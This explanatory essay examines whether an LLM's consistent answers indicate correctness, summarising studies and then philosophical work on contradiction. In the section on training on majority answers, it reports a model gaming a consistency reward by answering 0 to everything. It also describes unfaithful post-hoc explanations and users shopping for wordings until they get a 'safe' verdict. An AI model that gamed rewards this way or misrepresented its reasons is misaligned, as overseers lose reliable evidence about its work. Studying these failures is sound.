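Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original form and in five rewordings. On average, the models gave more than one answer across the different wordings for 15–30% of the questions. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more stable (correlation 0.79). Among smaller models, the more stable ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51).

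The scores suggest a simple reason for the second result. Six of the small models score between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, where chance is 25%. They would get scores like these if each always chose the same option number, whatever the question. Such a model would be perfectly stable, but its answers would be useless. Stability is therefore informative about a model only if there is other evidence that the model responds to the question.

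### Stability and accuracy on single questions

A user with one model needs to know whether its stable answers are more often right than its unstable ones. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They drew 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and scored how much the answers shifted.

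They measure how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 16 models, stability under irrelevant text reached 0.917 on arithmetic word problems, compared with 0.861 for plain repeated sampling. On short factual questions the figures were 0.823 and 0.792, but on high-school statistics questions they were only 0.597 and 0.577. Asking the models how confident they were worked worse, with values close to chance (0.49 to 0.54) on all six benchmarks.

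The advantage of changing the surrounding text over repeated sampling fits the argument from agreement. Thirty samples from one prompt can all be wrong because of the same feature of that prompt. When the surrounding text varies, the samples have less in common, though they still come from the same model.

Stability also predicts success for agents, which take several steps and use tools. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several texts. Mehta counted how many different sequences of searches and other actions each agent used on each question. The agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time on questions where they used four or more.

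Part of this gap arises because easy questions produce both stable behaviour and right answers. When Mehta compared questions of similar difficulty, the link between stability and accuracy was weaker, and for Claude it disappeared once he controlled for difficulty as a continuous quantity. On the hardest questions, stable behaviour still went with higher accuracy for all four models when answers were scored by shared words. The original scoring had shown the opposite for three of the four, because it marked answers like "Pasek and Paul" wrong when the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

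Many stable answers to hard questions were still wrong. The first scoring method rejected 52 of 61 such answers, and Mehta judged about 70% of those rejections to be correct. That leaves roughly 36 real errors, so a user who trusted an agent on a hard question because it was consistent would have been wrong more often than right.

Abstaining when runs disagreed was more useful than taking a majority vote. When the agents answered only if three runs agreed, the accuracy of Llama, Claude and GPT-5 rose from 74–82% to 87–88%, but they left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs added at most two points for any model. An early wrong step often leads an agent to the same wrong answer each time, and neither voting nor abstaining can remove such errors.

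Stable errors may also make up a growing share of all errors. They accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of those of Llama, the least stable of the four models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models get larger, errors that vary between samples become rarer, while errors that repeat stay as common or become more common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes one group of results on difficult science questions in which agreement among a model's samples was high in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The same stability score can therefore correspond to very different accuracy for different models and questions, and a user has to measure that accuracy on similar questions with known answers.

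### Stable answers and the reasons behind them

A system may give a stable and correct answer for reasons other than the ones it states. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested this with six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts its answer relied on. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as a real cause if the answer changed, and called the share of such concepts the faithfulness of the explanation.

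Only 23% of the listed concepts passed. Answers that stayed the same over ten runs tended to have less faithful explanations (correlation −0.47). Correct answers also scored lower on faithfulness than wrong ones (0.21 versus 0.40). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model may reach a stable answer by taking the same shortcut each time and adding an explanation afterwards.

The faithfulness measure makes this conclusion doubtful, because an unstable answer often changes between two runs even when nothing is deleted. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, two runs will differ 42% of the time. With a 95% to 5% split, they will differ less than 10% of the time. Unless the second round of questions used no random sampling, unstable answers would get higher faithfulness scores by chance alone, and the score does not correct for this. Redundant evidence also distorts the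 score. If a patient has three clear signs of a disease, a good doctor would give the same diagnosis without any one of them, so this test would score her explanation at zero.

In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they listed. This low overlap may show only that such lists are unstable, not that the models agreed without common reasons. When a single model answered the same question twice, its two lists overlapped by only 3–14%.

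### When a model approves its own work

Another kind of consistency matters when a model reviews its own writing. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked a model to produce something with a given property and later asked the same model whether the output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer the new question. This comes closer to testing logical consistency than repeated sampling does, because it compares the model's answers on two different tasks.

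One study applied twelve consistency tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared the scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a list confirmed by clinicians. After the study controlled for medical exam results, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

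This result is less secure than it first appears. Mancoridis and Hitzig had 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but the pattern is a difference between models, and they had only ten models. When they allowed for this, the p-value rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. Much of the effect also came from one test, in which the model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.

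A tendency to say yes could explain both halves of the finding. A model that approves whatever it reads will approve its own work, which raises its consistency on many of these tests, and it may also accept an incomplete plan for treating a patient. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from consistent use of concepts. Under either explanation, a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct, and a developer who chooses the model that approves most often could be making a mistake.

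### Training a probe to be consistent

A tester can infer that answers are right from their agreement only if they have little other reason to agree. Training a system to be consistent gives its answers another reason to agree. The training may also make them more accurate, but the tester can no longer infer this from their consistency.

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in the early 2020s to find, without labelled answers, which claims a language model represents as true. They trained a probe on the model's activations for pairs of opposite claims, such as "this program halts" and "this program does not halt". The probe had to give the two claims probabilities that sum to 1, and could not put both near one half. The researchers hoped that truth would be the main feature of the activations to fit these rules.

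Features other than truth can fit the consistency rules equally well. A probe that reverses every correct verdict also gives opposite claims probabilities that sum to 1. So does a probe that tracks what a particular group would say, provided the group always affirms one claim in each pair and denies the other. Sebastian Farquhar and others showed in 2023, as Gorbett and colleagues recount, that such methods can find prominent yes-or-no features unrelated to truth. The consistency rules narrow down the candidates, but choosing among the rest requires information beyond those rules.

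Gorbett and colleagues found a related problem in their own probes, although they trained these with labelled answers. A system that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" contradicts itself. If it accepts only the second claim, its answers are consistent but still wrong, which the team calls a flip. Because the team trained the probes on both claims in each pair, many of the probes' errors were flips.

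If two systems both accept the same two contradictory claims, a tester knows without an answer key that they share an error. Depending on the data and the type of probe, this check found between 5% and 77% of the false claims that two probes both accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one probe accepted the false claim and rejected the true claim that contradicted it. The check finds no errors in a system that never contradicts itself, however many false claims that system accepts. A detector trained to pick out false claims among those that both systems accepted had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only about 0.65 on new ones.

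### Training on majority answers

Since 2025, researchers have trained reasoning models on problems without answer keys by rewarding agreement. The model answers each problem many times, and training reinforces the samples that match the most common answer, which is presumed to be right.

An idealised example shows how this can improve accuracy while destroying the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose a model answers 100 problems. On 70 of them, it is right half the time, and its wrong answers are all different. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer half the time, and its remaining wrong answers are all different. Its overall accuracy is 44%, but when two of its answers to the same problem agree, they are right about 73% of the time, so agreement is evidence of correctness.

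Now suppose that training makes the model always give the answer it previously gave most often on each problem. Accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now gives the same answer every time, even on the 30 problems it gets wrong. Two samples that agree are therefore right 70% of the time, the same as one sample. The model also no longer produces the right answer on those 30 problems, so later rounds of voting cannot recover it.

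*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching the majority of its sampled answers drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Agreement among the model's samples rose much faster when the target was the majority answer than when it was the true answer, but accuracy did not rise to match.

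Real training can also have wider effects than the example shows, because what a model learns on one problem affects its answers to others. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that accuracy on problems outside the training set first improved and later collapsed. During the collapse, the reward for agreement jumped to its maximum, so anyone tracking only agreement would have thought that training was going well.

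*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, rewarded for consistent answers, gave the final answer 0 to unrelated questions after 846 steps of training on science problems. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. All its samples gave the same answer, so it received the full reward. Answering 0 to every question is the easiest way to be perfectly consistent, like always choosing the same option number on a multiple-choice test.

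Majority training does not always end this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when it can replace training on verified answers, focusing on whether the errors in the votes have a common component across a batch of problems. If wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they can largely cancel out, while the right votes reinforce one another. If the wrong votes all push the same way, as with the answer 0, their effects add up. Independence of errors therefore matters when training a model on agreement, as well as when treating agreement as evidence of truth.

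*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard called TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when right answers begin to disappear from the samples, before a wrong majority becomes fixed. Another method, CoVo, rewards reasoning whose intermediate steps consistently support its final answer. Both methods derive the reward from the model's own output, so they can still reward an error that the model makes consistently at every step.

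## Can an inconsistent system be reliable?

A system that contradicts itself can still be right about most things, and consistency doesn't guarantee correct answers. Mathematicians used the early calculus successfully for well over a century while critics called it contradictory. In classical logic, a theory that proves one contradiction proves every statement, but how much harm a contradiction does depends on how people reason from it and whether anyone is looking for a way to exploit it.

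### Wittgenstein, Turing and the bridge

In 1939 Alan Turing attended a Cambridge course on the foundations of mathematics taught by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Students' notes of their exchanges appeared in 1976 as *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics*. Wittgenstein argued that a contradiction does no harm before anyone runs into it. Marion and Okada, in *Wittgenstein on Contradiction and Consistency*, quote his example of a country with two statutes about feast days. One seats the vice-president next to the president, and the other seats him between two ladies. If the vice-president is ill on every feast day, nobody notices the conflict. When he recovers, people can change a rule, and nothing was wrong with the earlier feasts.

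Turing thought the harm from an inconsistent system would come when people applied it. He imagined giving clerks a system of calculation, "and they build a bridge with it and the bridge falls down". Someone then finds a contradiction in the system. Wittgenstein replied that bridges fall because someone used a wrong law of nature or calculated wrongly. He answered the worry that everything follows from a contradiction by saying, "don't draw any conclusions from a contradiction". Turing objected that people could get round this rule and reach any conclusion they liked "without actually going through the contradiction".

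The philosopher Charles Chihara later spelled out the objection. Suppose the clerks derive "this beam can carry 10 tonnes" on page 3 and "this beam cannot carry 10 tonnes" on page 400. From the first statement, classical logic lets them infer "if this beam cannot carry 10 tonnes, a thin cable will hold the bridge". From that and the statement on page 400, they can infer "a thin cable will hold the bridge". They never write the two conflicting statements side by side, so nothing prompts them to apply Wittgenstein's rule.

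Marion and Okada reply that the inference from page 3 already relies on the principle that everything follows from a contradiction, and that a logic without this principle blocks it. They are right, but their reply makes Wittgenstein's advice more demanding, because the clerks now need different rules of inference and cannot just watch for contradictions.

In *Contradictions and falling bridges*, Matthíasson (2020) offers another defense of Wittgenstein. He argues that a contradiction always includes a false statement, and that this statement, rather than the contradiction itself, brings the bridge down. That may be true of any particular collapse. But a wrong figure for the strength of steel leads to wrong answers about steel, while a contradiction in classical logic lets us derive every false statement about the bridge.

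According to *Not a difference of opinion* (Vanrie 2024), Turing wavered between a logical observation and an empirical prediction. As a matter of logic, the inconsistent system contains a derivation of "a thin cable will hold the bridge". Whether the clerks will ever write the derivation down is an empirical question that depends on what they are trying to do.

### Logics that tolerate contradictions

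Wittgenstein predicted that mathematicians would one day study contradictory systems and "be proud of having emancipated themselves from consistency", a remark that Hewitt (2013) quotes in *"Hidden" contradictions*. Logicians now have many paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

The usual derivation of an arbitrary statement B from A and "not A" first infers "A or B" from A, then infers B from "A or B" and "not A". Many paraconsistent logics reject the second step, called disjunctive syllogism. On one justification, a statement can be true, false or both. If A is both and B is only false, "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not A" is true because A is false, so the step leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

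Giving up this step rules out useful inferences. A developer who knows that a fault is in the parser or the runtime, and then learns that it is not in the parser, would normally conclude that it is in the runtime. In such a logic, she can conclude only that either the fault is in the runtime or her information about the parser is contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* describes mathematicians who prove results of the form "the classical theorem or a contradiction" and then need classical logic to rule out the contradiction.

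She also loses the guarantee that simple consistency gives for safety claims. An inconsistent theory with a paraconsistent logic can prove both that a program is safe and that it crashes on input 17, so a proof of safety no longer establishes that the program is safe.

Some guarantees can still hold in an inconsistent system. In the 1970s Robert Meyer combined the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a relevant logic, which requires a connection between premises and conclusion. He showed by finitary means that no contradiction in the resulting theory could affect a numerical calculation. His proof uses a model in which all even numbers count as equal, and so do all odd numbers. In this model, "0 = 2" is both true and false, but "0 = 1" is only false, so the theory cannot prove "0 = 1". This is close to what Hilbert wanted, but Meyer's theory turned out to lack some theorems of PA, so his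 result does not settle whether PA is consistent.

### The early calculus

To find how fast x² grows at x = 3, a seventeenth-century mathematician would increase x by a tiny amount o. The square grows by (3 + o)² − 9 = 6o + o², and dividing by o gives 6 + o. He would then drop the o and answer 6, which is correct. But the division requires o to be nonzero, and dropping o treats it as zero.

In *The Analyst* (1734), Berkeley mocked such increments as "ghosts of departed quantities" and attributed the correct results to errors that cancel out. Anyone who freely assumed both that an increment o is zero and that it is not zero could have proved anything. If o is zero, then 1 × o = 2 × o, and if o is also not zero, dividing by it gives 1 = 2. Mathematicians avoided this by dividing first and dropping the o afterwards, and they could check many of their results against known areas and the motions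 of planets.

Bryson Brown and Graham Priest turned this habit into a formal method in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). They divide the assumptions into consistent groups and limit what can pass between them. In the example, the group in which o is not zero yields 6 + o. Only this result passes to the group in which o is zero, which yields 6. The restriction matters because a weaker logic alone may not be enough. *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus* (Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer, 2017) shows that one reconstruction with a weakened form of negation still proves everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection to Brown and Priest's method, which is that someone who believes the conclusion ought to believe all the premises together. On this view, the method explains how mathematicians found correct answers but not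 what justified them.

The calculus may not be a case of inconsistent reasoning. *Eliminating inconsistency in science* (Newman, 2014) reviews a book by Peter Vickers, who finds that neither Newton nor Leibniz reasoned inconsistently, though Johann Bernoulli perhaps did. Vickers concludes that inconsistency in science is rarer and less harmful than philosophers have thought. Newman finds his analyses convincing but objects that they cover only physics and mathematics. In both fields, people can often check a result without relying on the theory that produced it.

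### Frege's arithmetic after Russell's paradox

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic, but his system was inconsistent. One of his axioms, Basic Law V, stated that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both, and Russell derived his paradox from it. Since a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion), the system also proves that 0 = 1. Turing had this in mind when he said that someone could use the paradox to get a wrong multiplication.

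Even so, Frege's main proofs can be saved. He needed Law V to prove Hume's Principle, that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off one to one. The usual axioms for the natural numbers follow from Hume's Principle without using Law V again. In the 1980s, logicians proved that Hume's Principle is consistent if second-order arithmetic is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) calls the derivation of the axioms from Hume's Principle a deep accomplishment that the inconsistency overshadowed until late in the twentieth century.

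Readers in 1903 could not easily have seen this. As Heck (2019) explains in *The Basic Laws of Cardinal Number*, almost every result in that part of Frege's book formally depends on a principle that leads directly to the paradox. Someone had to go through the proofs and show that Frege used the principle only for convenience. Until then, people had good reason to believe his theorems about numbers only because they already knew them to be true, and his proofs gave them no further reason.

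An inconsistent system can also be hard to repair. Marion and Okada give the example of the logician Alonzo Church, who found a contradiction in a system he had published in 1932 and issued a revised version the next year. In 1935, Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser showed that the revised system was inconsistent too.

### The preface paradox

Some inconsistent sets of beliefs do not need to be revised. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who has checked every sentence of a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. The sentences and the preface cannot all be true, yet the author seems reasonable.

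Suppose a book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a preface saying that the book contains at least one error is about 95% likely to be right. Giving up that belief could make the author's beliefs consistent, but the author would lose a belief that is very probably true.

The author's probabilities are coherent. The problem is the rule that anyone who believes several statements should also believe that they are all true. One can reply that the author doesn't strictly believe each sentence but only finds it highly probable, which leaves no inconsistency to explain. The practical advice is the same either way. If the program assistant calls each of 300 programs safe and adds that it has probably misjudged at least one, a developer can reasonably rely on any single verdict but should not rely on a plan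 that fails if any of the 300 is wrong.

### Local conflicts in learned systems

A learned system does not derive every statement from a contradiction. If the program assistant says in one session that a program halts and in another that it runs forever, it does not then say that 0 = 1, and its answers about other programs may be as accurate as before. Most of the models in the earlier tests contradicted themselves on some questions but still answered many others correctly.

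But a contradiction can affect later steps without explosion. Suppose the assistant keeps notes during a long task. An early note gives the size of a buffer as 64 bytes, and a later one gives it as 128. Each later step may rely on either note, so the assistant could allocate 64 bytes and then approve a function that writes 128. The program would then overflow the buffer, even though no step drew a conclusion from the two notes together.

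A developer who finds a contradiction can check how far the problem extends. With Frege's system, logicians could trace which proofs needed the faulty axiom. A language model's answers come with no record of what they depend on, so the developer has to test other questions, starting with ones about the same function and then trying less closely related ones.

### Contradictions that someone looks for

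This tolerant view assumes that people meet contradictions by accident. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom fits that assumption. Newman reports that it conflicted with another principle of physics for almost a decade before anyone noticed, because the derivation of the conflict was long and only Wolfgang Pauli attempted it. Physicists who used the theory for other purposes were unlikely to find the conflict by accident.

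Turing's clerks were also trying to build a sound bridge. Suppose instead that a contractor profits from any derivation that permits a thinner cable. In an inconsistent classical system such a derivation always exists, and the contractor has a reason to look for it. He can find one without noticing that the system is inconsistent, just by trying derivations until one passes inspection.

The same can happen with the program assistant. Suppose a program is unsafe, but the assistant wrongly calls it safe for 5% of the possible wordings of the question. A developer who asks once has a 5% chance of being misled. If the errors are independent, a colleague who wants the program released and tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one "safe" verdict, and with 60 wordings the chance is 95%. If he submits only the favourable answer, the reviewer sees no contradiction, so a rule against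 drawing conclusions from contradictions doesn't help her. A log of every question would show her that he had asked repeatedly.

An attacker can exploit a consistent system too, by looking for programs it misjudges. A contradiction gives him more freedom, because he can choose the program first and then look for a wording that produces the verdict he wants.

An optimiser can exploit a fault in a checker without anyone intending it to. Suppose it generates candidate solutions and keeps whatever the checker accepts, and one candidate in a million passes only because of the fault. On an easy task, where half the candidates are genuine solutions, about two in a million accepted results are false. With the same checker, on a task so hard that only one candidate in 100 million is genuine, about 99% of accepted results are false. The fault in Lean's kernel behind the 2026 Collatz "disproof" was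 of this kind.

### When a contradiction should lower trust

A contradiction should lower trust in other answers that may share its cause. If the program assistant contradicts itself about the length of an array, its other claims about array lengths become doubtful, but its explanations of error messages may be unaffected. A contradiction matters more when the system or its users combine many answers into one conclusion, because a single false premise can then undermine the result. If a proof checker accepts a contradiction, even a rare fault is a reason to distrust every accepted result that an untrusted source could have produced by exploiting it. The same is true of any system whose outputs someone selects for passing a check. An independent check of a result can restore trust in it.

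How much a contradiction matters also depends on how many questions the developer asked to find it. Suppose that 90% of assistants are good and contradict themselves on 1% of test questions, while the other 10% are poor and do so on 20%. If she asks one question at random and finds a contradiction, the probability that her assistant is poor rises from 10% to about 69%. If she asks 100 independent questions and finds only one contradiction, her assistant is almost certainly good.

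If a user finds a contradiction only after searching through thousands of wordings, she learns little about whether the assistant is good, because even a good one probably contradicts itself somewhere. She does learn that someone else could find the contradiction, which matters if other people gain from a wrong answer.
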